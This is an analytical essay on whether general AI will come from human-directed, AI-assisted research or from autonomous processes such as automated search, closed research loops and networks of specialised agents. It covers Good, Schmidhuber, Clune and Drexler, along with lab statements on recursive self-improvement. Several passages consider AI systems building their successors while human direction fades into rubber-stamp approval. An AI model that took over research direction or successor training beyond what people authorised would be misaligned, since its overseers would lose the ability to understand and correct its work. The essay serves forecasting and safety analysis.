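# Will People Build General AI with AI Assistance, or Will Narrow AI Systems Reach It on Their Own?

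## Two routes to general AI and how to tell them apart

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, can do essentially any cognitive task that a person can. DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began with the goal of building it, as the physicist Anthony Aguirre notes in his essay against doing so, *Keep the Future Human* (2025). A narrow system is competent at only a limited range of tasks, however well it does them. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is narrow because it can only play chess.

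General AI could arrive by either of two routes. On the assisted route, people choose the research direction and decide what to build, and AI does part of the work. On the autonomous route, systems that are not yet general reach general ability through a process that people no longer direct. The route depends on who sets the direction, regardless of how much of the work AI does. A company where AI writes all the code and runs every experiment is still on the assisted route if its staff pick the problems and decide which model to train next.

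The autonomous route could take three forms. In automated search, people write a program that tries out designs for AI systems and builds on whatever works, then leave it running. The computer scientist Jeff Clune calls such a program an AI-generating algorithm and contrasts this approach with assembling the parts of an intelligent machine by hand. In a closed research loop, AI does the work of a laboratory's staff by choosing the problems, running the experiments, judging the results and building the next system, which then takes over the job. In a network of specialists, many narrow systems pass work to one another until together they can do what none of them can do alone. Some writers call this patchwork general AI.

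### Thresholds for general AI

The phrase "any cognitive task that a person can do" does not specify which person. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting work, treats AGI as a family of related concepts with different strategic implications, and these concepts differ widely.

One of the lower bars for general AI is the ability of an ordinary adult. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive abilities that well-educated people commonly have and deliberately excludes specialised know-how of economic value, so a system could meet the definition and still be unable to do a tax lawyer's job. "High-level machine intelligence", a definition common in expert surveys, sets a slightly higher bar by requiring AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

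Expertise in every field is a much harder condition to meet. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts and can also learn new skills, and he points out that no human has this kind of intelligence. Definitions of "expert" vary. On Morris and colleagues' 2023 scale, summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), it means performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* goes further than either by requiring AI to beat the top experts at virtually every cognitive task that people can do remotely, at least twice as fast and within a factor of five on cost.

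Other definitions are economic. One common version requires a system to do "most economically valuable work" at human level or better. Aguirre mentions a cruder one, reportedly from leaked documents, in which OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that generates $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI. The most demanding definition is a system that could run an economy unaided. Such a system would need more than expert answers in every field, because it would have to keep power stations, supply chains and public budgets working for years and handle unforeseen events without human help.

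Which route comes first can depend on how capable a system must be to count as general AI. AI will reach a low threshold sooner, when people are more likely to still be running the laboratories, so a low threshold favours the assisted route. A higher threshold leaves more time for people to stop directing AI research before it is reached. People may well build a system as able as a typical adult, with a great deal of AI help, and AI may then advance to expertise in everything without them. Two forecasters could then agree about every event and still give opposite answers because they set different thresholds.

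### Five questions about who directs the work

Researchers published several scales of AI autonomy in 2026. The scales number their levels differently but use much the same criteria. Five questions cover most of what is needed to classify a case.

- Who sets the goal? *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open model for mathematics and search, puts the boundary between high and full autonomy at this point. With high autonomy, AI plans, executes and iterates within objectives that people have defined. With full autonomy it identifies the research objectives as well.
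- Who chooses the experiments? A person can hand over this choice and keep the goal.
- Who judges the results? Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, distinguish a person who reviews each change from a person who only audits outcomes and controls deployment while an automatic signal does the scoring. In a closed loop, on their definition, the system applies its own improvements without human review.
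- Who decides to train the successor? Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, call this authorisation: approving steps whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if they were wrong, such as a costly training run.
- Was the improving system itself narrow at the start? This one has no bearing on who is in charge. It shows whether a case fits the literal idea of narrow AI growing into general AI.

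Over a career, people often move from carrying out tasks to choosing methods and then to setting goals. Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a new employee who fixes a broken export button on request, a more experienced one who finds out why a network slows down under load, and senior staff who decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Claude can now supply the method for an underspecified problem but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to choose. Much of the disagreement about the two routes concerns choosing goals, which researchers call direction-setting or research taste.

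OpenAI writes in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its staff still choose what the research focuses on, pick which ideas and findings to follow up, and make the final decision on expanding, halting or releasing a system. By this account, OpenAI was on the assisted route.

Formal approval can be misleading, though, because a manager who signs whatever an agent proposes has not decided much. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which experimenters covertly assigned people's AI agents an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. It might be wrong to put such a case on the assisted route just because a person approved the decision.

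A single answer doesn't fit a whole company either. *ZGCM-1* rates its own work task by task. Experimentation and deployment reached high autonomy, while the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithm stayed at partial automation, where people specify the procedure and AI carries it out. Pistillo and colleagues worry that people may remain involved in most of a company's work while AI already leads every task in one line of research. It therefore makes sense to classify each line of research separately.

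### Four cases

The table applies the questions to four kinds of system, all simplified.

| Case | Sets the goal | Chooses the experiments | Judges the results | Decides to train the successor | Narrow at the start? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tuning of a model's settings | Engineer | Program, from a fixed menu | Fixed score | Engineer | Yes | Assisted |
| Coding agent with a supervising engineer | Engineer | Agent, with corrections | Engineer | Company | No | Assisted |
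| Agent that rewrites its own code against a fixed benchmark | People, by picking the benchmark | Agent | Benchmark score | Agent for its own code, people for the model underneath | Usually not | Assisted, as long as people pick the benchmarks |
| Market of specialised agents | Many separate buyers | Each agent, for its own task | Buyers | Each agent's owner | Yes | Depends on who the buyers and owners are |

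Automated tuning is the easy case. Before training a model, engineers must fix settings such as the number of layers and the size of each learning step. A tuning program tries one combination and uses the resulting score to pick the next, perhaps hundreds of times over. No person chooses the individual trials. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) would call this "closed-loop autonomy", its term for systems that select experiments and learn from them within a predefined question and experimental space. This is far weaker than the closed research loop described above, because the tuning program cannot reject the whole design and propose another.

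When people supervise a coding agent, their share of the work can become very small. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, describes an agent that writes a plan, implements it, runs evaluations, records the outcome and revises its to-do list, for hours or days at a stretch. The researcher occasionally checks in, reads the report and changes the priorities. The guide includes these checks in the method and warns that an agent may pursue an unproductive direction for too long. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) calls this arrangement human-verified and AI-executed research, in which the AI may carry out many steps but a person decides whether to accept the result.

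*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, offers a finer scale. It breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 4, labelled "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. So even a company that scored 4 on every task would be on the assisted route.

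An agent that rewrites its own code is harder to assign to either route. It consists of a model and the software around it, including its instructions, tools and memory. The agent edits that software, runs a benchmark and keeps the edits that raise its score, usually while the model itself stays the same. Chen and colleagues call this bounded self-refinement, because the evaluator is fixed and external and the improvement converges. Open-ended self-improvement would also change the system's criteria for what counts as better. They surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all of the work was bounded.

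If people chose a benchmark, left an automated search running and came back to a general AI, that would surely be the autonomous route. People start every process, so the classification depends on who directs it afterwards. Present examples count as assisted because the gains on one benchmark run out, and a person then has to decide what the agent should get better at next. The classification would change if an agent could make that decision well, or if one benchmark turned out to be rich enough to lead all the way to general ability.

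The market is the only case in which every participant could be truly narrow and the whole might still become general. An agent that translates contracts buys legal checking from a second agent, which buys database searches from a third, and nobody sets an overall goal. While people own the agents, retrain them and pay for the results, people still direct the system through thousands of small decisions, much as they do in an ordinary economy. That is no longer true once agents commission and pay for the training of other agents. The change could happen gradually, with no single moment of handover, so it would be harder to say when it happened than in any other form of the autonomous route.

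### Systems that are neither narrow nor general

The idea of narrow AI becoming general on its own comes from a time when AI tools were narrow. Today's assistants run on foundation models, large models that a company trains once on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that most experts still class ChatGPT as narrow, along with Siri and Alexa, while others think current models have passed that level, and a few already call them general. Aguirre considers "narrow" misleading for language models. Their makers first train them to predict words, but doing this well takes so many different abilities that the resulting system is surprisingly general.

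Aguirre's position seems stronger. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* itself defines narrow AI as a system that performs a single function, which hardly describes a foundation model that writes code, analyses images and does mathematics. But these models' abilities are uneven. The same paper describes them as excelling in reading, writing, mathematics and general knowledge and doing poorly in long-term memory storage and speed. To become general, a foundation model has to fill these gaps, whereas a chess program would have to start almost from nothing.

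If only systems that began narrow qualify, automated search and the network of specialists remain candidates, but a closed research loop of language-model agents does not. Leading companies say they are working towards such a loop. Excluding it would settle the question through the choice of terms, so the definition of the autonomous route covers systems that are "not yet general", whether or not they are narrow.

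### Three claims and a disputed term

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three claims of very different strength that people often confuse when they argue about AI building AI.

The weakest claim is that AI assists AI research, which hardly anyone disputes. But saving effort at one stage may not shorten the whole research cycle, because a shortage of computing power may still delay experiments and promising ideas may fail.

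A stronger claim is that each generation of models helps more with building the next. This requires models to improve at the tasks that hold research back, and the additional research to produce better models. Neither is guaranteed, and as Sienicki and Sienicki observe, a feedback loop "supplies no growth law by itself". The loop may speed up, or it may fade as improvements become harder to find.

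The strongest claim is that AI sustains the process without people, generating, evaluating and implementing one improvement after another. Only this claim describes the autonomous route, because the other two could both be true for decades while people still directed every project.

The same facts support different interpretations because they are mostly evidence about the weaker claims. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It describes how some observers see the use of AI in research as the early stage of a self-improvement loop, while others compare it to the replacement of machine code by modern programming languages. Toner and colleagues doubt that more data on automation would resolve the disagreement, because the two groups make different assumptions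 about how AI research works.

"Recursive self-improvement", the usual term for AI improving AI over successive generations, adds to the confusion. Some companies apply it to any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, and others only to a fully autonomous process, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. Anthropic uses the term strictly, for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor "fully autonomously". OpenAI writes of its "progress toward" recursive self-improvement and reserves "full" for a stage that it does not yet know how to reach safely. In another document, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI writes that self-improvement could occur "even while people remain involved". Elon Musk has said that each of xAI's Grok models is built by the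 one before it, but conceded that the process was not yet fully automated.

If a model writes all the code for its successor and runs the training, while the company's staff decide what the successor should be good at, the work clearly belongs to the assisted route. It counts as recursive self-improvement under the loosest usage of the term, but not under Anthropic's. OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is ambiguous in the same way. The company describes a system that works under human supervision, while Fortune (2026) describes one that could set its own research questions. Both descriptions can be true, and whether reaching the target would end the assisted route depends on how much the supervisors still decide.

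### The order of two dates

The two routes differ in which comes first, general AI or AI research that runs without human direction. General AI will have arrived by the assisted route if it comes first, and by the autonomous route if such research comes first and then produces it.

The condition "and then produces" is needed because one laboratory could start an undirected loop that leads nowhere while another laboratory's staff build general AI in the usual way. The network of specialists fits awkwardly, because it might become general without doing any AI research. In that case, the relevant date is when people stopped steering the network.

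Pistillo and colleagues consider the handover to undirected research complete only when AI agents have both the capability and the authority to do the work, review it and make the decisions. Capability could come years before authority if companies or governments insisted on keeping people in charge. During those years, general AI might arrive by the assisted route even though AI agents were capable of doing the research without people.

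Forecasters care about the order chiefly because the pace of progress depends on it. While people direct the research, it can go no faster than they can choose and check the work, and Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck there. If AI systems build their successors, the company expects the pace to depend on how much computing power is available or how quickly the systems find more efficient methods. Trends from years of human-directed work might then be poor predictors of the months that followed. Toner and colleagues add that people would understand less of the research and have less time to respond to its results.

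If AI research draws on every kind of thinking that people do, only a general AI could do it undirected, so undirected AI research could never come before general AI. Some definitions come close to building in this order. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, for example, uses the automation of scientific research, from hypothesis to experiment, as one of its thresholds. *A breakdown of AI capability levels* instead keeps the milestones separate, with one scale for how much AI multiplies the labour of AI researchers and another level for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. This allows for a system that is excellent at improving AI but poor at much else. Epoch AI also allows that future systems may make progress in ways that do not resemble human research at all, in which case a list of the tasks human researchers do would miss that progress completely.

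## Arguments about AI that designs better AI without people

The best-known argument that AI could design better AI comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than any person could. That machine could then design a still better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

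I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion begins after general AI has arrived. He thought that people would probably build the first ultraintelligent machine and that machines would design all the later ones. Until then, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and computers working closely together, with computers supplying speed and accuracy and people supplying imagination. He hoped that the results of this work by about 1980 would attract the money to build the ultraintelligent machine. He also guessed that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could make it ultraintelligent for about twice the cost, so even that last step would not require self-improvement. Good was therefore describing the assisted route, with the explosion coming afterwards. He thought the ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth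 century, but it was not.

Good's machine is by definition better than people at everything, including designing machines. The case for the autonomous route needs only a machine that surpasses people at designing machines, which could start the same chain of improvements before anyone had built general AI. But this case also requires showing that a machine could have this one ability while lacking many of the others.

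### A machine that proves its own improvements

In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) described a program meant to improve itself without people from the start. The program, called a Gödel machine, may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

The machine begins with two components. One interacts with the outside world and may be quite bad at it, and the other searches for proofs. The designer also supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the starting code, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function, which gives the machine its goal. A typical utility function is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

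*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *t* is the present step, *T* is the last one, *r* is the reward at each step and E is the expected value. The searcher generates pairs, each with a possible rewrite and an attempted proof that switching to it now gives a higher *u* than leaving the code alone. When a proof succeeds, the machine switches, even if the rewrite replaces the searcher itself. Leaving the code alone keeps open the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a successful proof also shows that waiting is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber can therefore prove that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given the axioms and the utility function.

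Proof is a demanding standard, though. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine would miss some good rewrites even with unlimited computing power. With limited power, it would also miss every improvement whose proof was too long to find. Schmidhuber answers that where no proof exists, people cannot do much either. That seems wrong for AI research, where people change something, train a model and keep the change if the results improve. They usually have no proof that the change had to work, so a Gödel machine would have to reject most of the advances that produced today's models.

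A working Gödel machine, if someone could build one, would be the clearest case of the autonomous route. People would write its axioms and choose its utility function, then make no further decisions. *2006* (2007), a survey marking 75 years of AI, describes the utility function as "user-defined".

### The manual path and the AI-generating algorithm

The most detailed case for the autonomous route, *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019), replaces proof with trial and error. Clune contrasts his AI-generating algorithm with what he calls the manual path, which he thinks nearly all AI researchers follow without saying so.

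The manual path has two phases. In the first, researchers discover the parts that an intelligent machine might need, such as memory, attention and exploration methods. The paper lists nearly sixty candidates and calls the list very partial. In the second, someone assembles the parts into one machine, which Clune considers a Herculean task that researchers rarely discuss. A part may work well with some parts and badly with others, the number of combinations is enormous, and engineers would have to debug a machine made of hundreds of components that are hard to inspect. The notable attempts he cites had combined roughly six to thirteen parts. The job might also need one very large team for years or decades, and Clune doubts that science is organised for this, because it rewards small teams that publish several papers a year.

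An AI-generating algorithm would learn the parts and the way they fit together. It rests on three "pillars":

- Learning the architecture, meaning the layout of the neural network, by automated search.
- Learning the learning algorithm. An inner loop trains a network on one task after another, and an outer loop adjusts the network so that it picks up new tasks faster. With a method of this kind, Clune's group trained a network on 600 tasks in sequence while limiting the usual tendency of new skills to overwrite old ones.
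- Generating the learning environments, meaning the tasks, data and virtual worlds in which the system learns, in a useful order. He considers this the hardest pillar and the least studied.

The third pillar is hard partly because people cannot simply make general intelligence the target. Clune borrows an example from the researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who imagine trying to breed intelligence by giving IQ tests to bacteria. Every bacterium fails, so there is no way to tell from the scores which ones to breed. A target can also lead people in the wrong direction. Engineers who set out to heat food faster would have improved ovens rather than invented the microwave, which came out of work on radar. If this is right, an automated search against a single benchmark is unlikely to reach general AI.

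He therefore prefers open-ended search, which keeps inventing new challenges along with systems that can meet them. He expects general AI to eventually appear as the solution to one of these challenges. His group's first attempt, POET, worked on obstacle courses for a simulated walking robot. It started with an easy course and a controller that learned to cross it. Once the controller was good enough, POET made a slightly altered copy of the course and tested the existing controllers on it. It discarded courses that were too hard for every controller or too easy for any of them, and gave each remaining course a copy of the best controller to train further. POET also moved controllers between courses, which often helped one that had stopped improving to progress again.

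POET could vary only the hills, gaps and tree stumps, so it could never have produced a door to open or a sum to do. Later work by the same group used a neural network to generate the training material, which in principle removes that limit. In the reported experiment, a second network learned to recognise handwritten digits four times faster from this material than from real examples. This is still very far from a curriculum for general intelligence. Clune says he does not know how to score an environment generator so that it keeps producing useful challenges.

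### Which path he expected to win

Clune thought the AI-generating algorithm was more likely than the manual path to produce general AI first, though he was highly uncertain and thought either could win. He argued that learned systems tend to replace hand-designed ones, that such an algorithm could use any amount of computing power as computing became cheaper, and that small teams could begin at once without a huge assembly project. He expected the manual path to produce better and more useful systems in the near and middle term.

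Computer vision is his main example of the first reason. Researchers first programmed vision systems by hand, which worked poorly. They then designed detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm combine the outputs. From about 2012 they had enough data and computing power to let a network learn the whole task, and it performed better. Speech recognition and translation followed the same pattern. When he wrote, architecture search had also beaten hand-designed networks on two well-known image benchmarks. However, Anthropic notes that all frontier models today still use the Transformer, which human researchers designed.

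This history is good evidence that learning beats hand-design, but much weaker evidence that people stop directing the work, because each time they began designing at a higher level. People who had designed edge detectors went on to design networks, and people who automate the learning algorithm then have to design the tasks it learns from. Clune recognises this last shift and wants to automate the tasks as well. But his only evidence that this is possible comes from the earlier steps, and in each of them a person still chose the problem and decided what counted as success.

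Clune's two paths therefore differ from the assisted and autonomous routes. He sorts projects by how much of the machine is learned, whereas the routes depend on who sets the direction. His list of parts includes planning, causal reasoning, theory of mind and language. Today's foundation models have some of each, although nobody built a separate module for any of them. The enormous project of assembling parts has so far not been necessary. Clune allowed for this when he wrote that the manual path might need only a few parts, and that it would then look more like an AI-generating algorithm. Measured by how much is learned, AI development has gone a good part of the way towards his prediction, but it has stayed on the assisted route because people still direct the research.

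### Evolution as proof

Clune's other main argument is that the learn-everything approach is the only one certain to work, because it has already worked. Darwinian evolution, a simple and unintelligent process, started from the simplest replicators and produced the human mind without having intelligence as a goal.

The argument refutes the idea that only an intelligent designer can produce general intelligence, so no principle rules out the autonomous route. However, Clune calls the computation that evolution used "unfathomable" and gives no figure. He hopes researchers can identify what made evolution work and reproduce it with far less computation, without needing a planet-sized computer. He predicts that a good theory of environments would reduce the computation required by orders of magnitude. Both depend on future discoveries, and the existence of the human mind does not make those discoveries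 any more likely.

He says that his confidence in the AI-generating algorithm would rise greatly if vastly more computing power became available tomorrow, and that without it the manual path has an advantage. His prediction therefore depends on how quickly computing costs fall compared with how much progress people make in the meantime. People have kept making progress, and they have used the extra computing power for foundation models.

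Evolution also offers only one success, and anyone asking the question must live on a planet where it succeeded, so it cannot show how often such a process reaches general intelligence. Clune says his research programme might teach us, among other things, how often general intelligence emerges after narrow intelligence does. Nobody knows this, and a forecaster of the autonomous route would need almost exactly that information.

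### The choices left to people

Clune expects the designers of an AI-generating algorithm to choose what the networks are made of, set up populations of agents in separate niches, and let successful agents move between niches. They would also have to choose how to score environments, and perhaps restrict the search to worlds with physics like ours, so that the resulting intelligence is relevant to human problems. He thinks this approach requires fewer such choices than the manual path, and that they are easier to get right.

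Whether the method belongs on the assisted route depends less on these choices than on how people arrive at the version that works. In one scenario, a researcher starts a run, goes to sleep and wakes up to general AI. Clune considers this far more conceivable with his approach than with the manual path, though unlikely any time soon. In a more ordinary scenario, a laboratory starts hundreds of runs over ten years, and after each one its staff study what went wrong and change the scoring. The last run may proceed without intervention, but people would have directed most of the search that led to it. If that run began from a weak system and did the rest alone, it would still count as the autonomous route, though only just. POET and its successors look much more like the early years of the second scenario.

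### Research by people and AI together

Some researchers who build self-improving AI argue against taking people out of the process. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) of Meta's research laboratory FAIR argue that companies should aim for "co-improvement", in which people build AI specifically to do research with them, from choosing problems and designing benchmarks to running experiments and analysing errors. They expect this to be faster and more achievable than autonomous self-improvement. They describe full recursive self-improvement, such as the Gödel machine, as still theoretical.

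Weston and Foerster give two reasons for expecting collaboration between people and AI to make faster progress than AI working alone. First, people and AI are currently good at different things, so a team of both can do more than either. Second, each of the field's major advances has combined new data with a new method, as when researchers trained the AlexNet network on the ImageNet picture collection, or Transformers on text from the web. Finding each combination took human researchers great effort and many wrong turns. Weston and Foerster believe that more shifts of this kind are still to be found, and that strong AI collaborators would help people find them sooner.

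Past breakthroughs support this less than they seem to. People made them when no AI could do research, so they cannot show whether AI would have needed people. The argument that people and AI have different strengths is better, but it holds only while people have strengths that AI lacks, and Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects. Their position paper includes no experiments comparing teams of people and AI with AI working alone.

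Weston and Foerster also accept that co-improvement, if it succeeds, ends in a superintelligence that can improve itself. They therefore disagree with advocates of autonomous research mainly about the order of events, and in their account general AI arrives while people are still involved. Laboratories may not follow this order, since Weston and Foerster acknowledge that leading ones are aiming for self-improving AI. Competition will keep people in the work if teams of people and AI are faster than AI alone, but if they are slower, only a deliberate choice by companies or governments would keep people involved.

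### An undiscovered core of intelligence

A minority of researchers expect language models never to reach general AI, however much companies add to them. They think intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet. As evidence, they point to the human brain. Its design has to fit into a rather small genome, and the cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of roughly similar units repeated across its surface. Yet with this same brain design, people went on to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors on the savannah needed. These researchers argue that a machine with the same kind of learning algorithm could pick up any job as people do. Some of them think one consumer graphics card might be enough to train it from scratch.

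The premise that general intelligence has a simple core is open to dispute. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes two opposing schools. One sees the brain as a messy collection of mechanisms that evolved for particular purposes, with general learning confined to certain modules if it exists at all. The other sees it as running one universal learning algorithm, and traces this idea to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has a simple, uniform structure. If the first school is right, there may be no such core, and general AI might need something closer to the long list of parts on the manual path.

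Those who think the core exists mostly expect human researchers to discover it through small experiments and openly published papers, with language models helping much as search engines and programming libraries do. If they are right, general AI would come by the assisted route, with unusually little assistance. A common objection is that language-model agents, which can already run experiments, might find the new method first. That would still be the assisted route if a laboratory's staff had told the agents to look for alternatives to language models and had picked out the promising ones, but it would be the autonomous route if the agents had decided to do this themselves and carried it through.

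The claim that the core is simple and takes little computing to train is also a reason to doubt that people will be the ones to find it, because a short algorithm is easier for automated search to find than a complicated one. If each candidate needed only one graphics card, a company with a hundred thousand of them could test a vast number of candidates, and the amount of computing required, the main weakness of Clune's approach, would matter much less. Someone would still need a way to recognise a promising candidate early, since a barely working version of the right idea might score worse than a well-tuned version of a wrong one.

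### Whether automating AI research requires general AI

Every general AI can do AI research, because AI research is a cognitive task. If only a general AI can do it, a closed research loop could never produce the first general AI, because the loop would already need one to run. If a narrow system specialized in code and experiments is enough, the loop could still produce general AI. Evolution and automated search avoid this question because neither does research in the human sense, but the closed loop currently attracts far more money and effort.

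Those who think that designing better AI requires general ability can point to the variety of the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) includes coming up with ideas, deciding which to pursue, designing experiments, looking after training runs and analysing results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that researchers must handle ambiguous goals and may wait a long time to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model. Coping with both is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from two case studies that agents could not yet do open-ended research on their own.

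The requirement is stricter when the goal is general AI, because the system has to make its successors good at law, teaching and management as well as programming. To do this, it needs some way to tell good legal advice from bad, for example. In mathematics and coding, a model can make many attempts and learn from an automatic check of each one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that progress in fields such as biology may depend on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the real world. A specialist system could therefore become extraordinarily good at making AI that is good at code without progressing to general AI.

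The same paper gives the best reasons for the opposite view. Its 22 authors include Clune, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work, since nearly all of it happens on computers and much of it has clear measures of success. AI companies also have a strong commercial motive to automate it, and they know their own work better than anyone else's. The paper acknowledges that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields, such as mathematics and cybersecurity, long before it is superhuman in general. It also acknowledges that nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow the rest.

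Automated research might also look unlike human research, as Epoch AI acknowledges. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* says that the open-ended skills it tested may not be on the critical path. A system with mediocre ideas could compensate by testing thousands of them, if the tests were cheap and reliable. It could also fill gaps in its knowledge the way a company does, by buying data or paying lawyers to grade its successor's answers. The lawyers would supply information but not choose the direction of the research.

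The answer also depends on the threshold for general AI. A system could run AI research alone and still fall well short of the top experts in every other field. It is less likely to fall short of an ordinary educated adult. A system that can plan a year of research, notice its own mistakes and judge doubtful evidence would probably have everyday mental abilities too, though it could lack some, since AI systems' abilities have been uneven so far.

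An AI system that specializes in AI research could acquire other skills indirectly. If it knew nothing about running a restaurant, it might collect records from restaurants, build a simulation and train a model to run one. If it could do this quickly for any job, some people would already call it general AI, because it could master any task on request. Whether people or narrow AI had created general AI would then depend on who built the research system. Others would not call it general AI until the trained models existed and worked. In their view, a narrow system would have produced general AI, possibly with nobody directing it.

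A narrow AI system that specializes in AI research could probably, in principle, design better AI without people, at least if general AI is defined by one of the higher thresholds. It is less clear whether the system could also choose its research direction well. If it couldn't, people would still be in charge, even if it did everything else.

### Incremental work and direction-setting

Anthropic argues that AI advances mostly through incremental work rather than sudden insight. Researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, while ideas on the scale of the Transformer come years apart. The company says its Claude models are already very good at this incremental work. It cites Edison's remark that genius is one per cent inspiration and ninety-nine per cent perspiration, and expects much of the work in the second category to be automatable.

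Anthropic itself raises the objection that the remaining one per cent matters most. A laboratory can run ten thousand experiments on a method that will never work. As experiments become cheaper, choosing which ones to run matters more, and the company's own staff report having far more ideas than they can pursue. Even in incremental work, where the task is to "see what breaks", someone has to decide whether a disappointing result means that the idea was bad, the code had a mistake or the model was too small.

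Weston and Foerster also describe a few major shifts with a great deal of smaller work between them. The two sides differ over whether general AI needs another such shift. If it doesn't, a system that is good at incremental work and adequate at everyday choices could continue from today's models by itself. Otherwise, the route depends on who finds the missing idea and recognises its value. Anthropic allows for this possibility in the first of three futures it describes, in which progress stalls until somebody finds a replacement for the Transformer, though it considers that future unlikely.

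Anthropic also argues that AI would speed up research even if it never acquired good judgement, because people could spend nearly all their time on direction and each could steer far more work. That may well be true, but it supports the assisted route. In the second future Anthropic describes, people still set directions and judge results while AI does most of the rest. In mid-2026, the company thought the evidence pointed to this future. Only its third future, in which AI systems build their own successors, is the autonomous route, and it requires AI to have its own judgement.

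Models might lack research taste for a while and then acquire it, as happened with explaining jokes. Good made a similar point in 1965, when he observed that many chess ideas that take imagination in an amateur are routine for a master. But a chess player finds out within hours whether an idea was good, and can play thousands of games. A research director chooses only a few major projects in a career and may wait years for the outcome, so there are far fewer examples to learn from. Models have improved at choosing the next step in a research session, where feedback comes quickly. Choosing what a laboratory should work on for the next two years is a different kind of decision, and AI would have to take it over from people for the autonomous route to begin.

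## Arguments about specialised systems combining into general AI

A large enough collection of narrow AI systems might together do everything that people can do, just as a hospital can treat almost any illness although none of its doctors could do so alone. General AI would then exist before anyone had built any single system that was general.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by the engineer Eric Drexler, sets out this possibility at book length. Drexler started from what companies were already selling, such as translation, image recognition and web search, and called these AI services. Each service does a bounded task with bounded time and resources, and can be superhuman at that task without being able to do anything else. Most writers on advanced AI at the time imagined a single machine that improves itself until it outdoes people at everything.

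### From single services to a comprehensive set

Drexler expects AI to take over human work one task at a time. This includes the tasks that make up AI research, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network architectures and designing chips. None of them requires a system that can do everything, and they depend on one another only loosely, so specialised tools can take them over separately. By 2017, researchers had programs that tuned a network's settings and others that found better architectures. A tool that speeds up AI research also helps researchers build the next tool faster, so AI technology can improve itself without any single system that rewrites its own code.

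The last step, automating the development of new services, makes the collection general. Developing a service is itself a task, which involves interpreting a request, suggesting a design, building and testing it, and improving it after customers have used it. Once AI can do all of this, customers can order a new service when no existing one does what they need. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services, where "comprehensive" means the same as "general" in "general AI".

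He pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a patch. A new task goes to the nearest service. If it falls into a gap between patches, a service that develops services builds a new one to cover it, so the first task of that kind takes longer. Software can already do a simple form of this matching by representing each item as a long list of numbers and looking for the closest lists. The Chinese company Alibaba used such a method to match billions of products and customers.

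The argument depends heavily on its first premise, that advances in AI will eventually allow the automation of every human task. Those tasks include all of AI research, so anyone who doubts that AI can acquire research taste will reject the premise. Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. He argues more convincingly that full automation would not require a general agent than that full automation will happen.

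### Guidance from outside the research loop

Drexler distinguishes three ways people can be involved in automated research. They can participate by doing part of the work, which can slow it down. They can guide the research by setting objectives and assessing results, and they can monitor it so that they can step in if something looks dangerous. Because only participation happens inside the research loop, he thinks AI could run the loop at full speed while people guided it from outside.

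This sounds like the assisted route, because people still set the goals. But he thinks that basic research, on things like algorithms and training methods, could go well with relatively little guidance. Some of that guidance could be feedback signals that help the system allocate its resources. He also expects AI to learn to predict what people would approve of. If a laboratory used such a predictor in place of its staff, the research would continue towards goals that people had once expressed, but nobody would be choosing between projects any more. The same diagram of the research process could therefore describe either route, depending on how much the people outside the loop decide.

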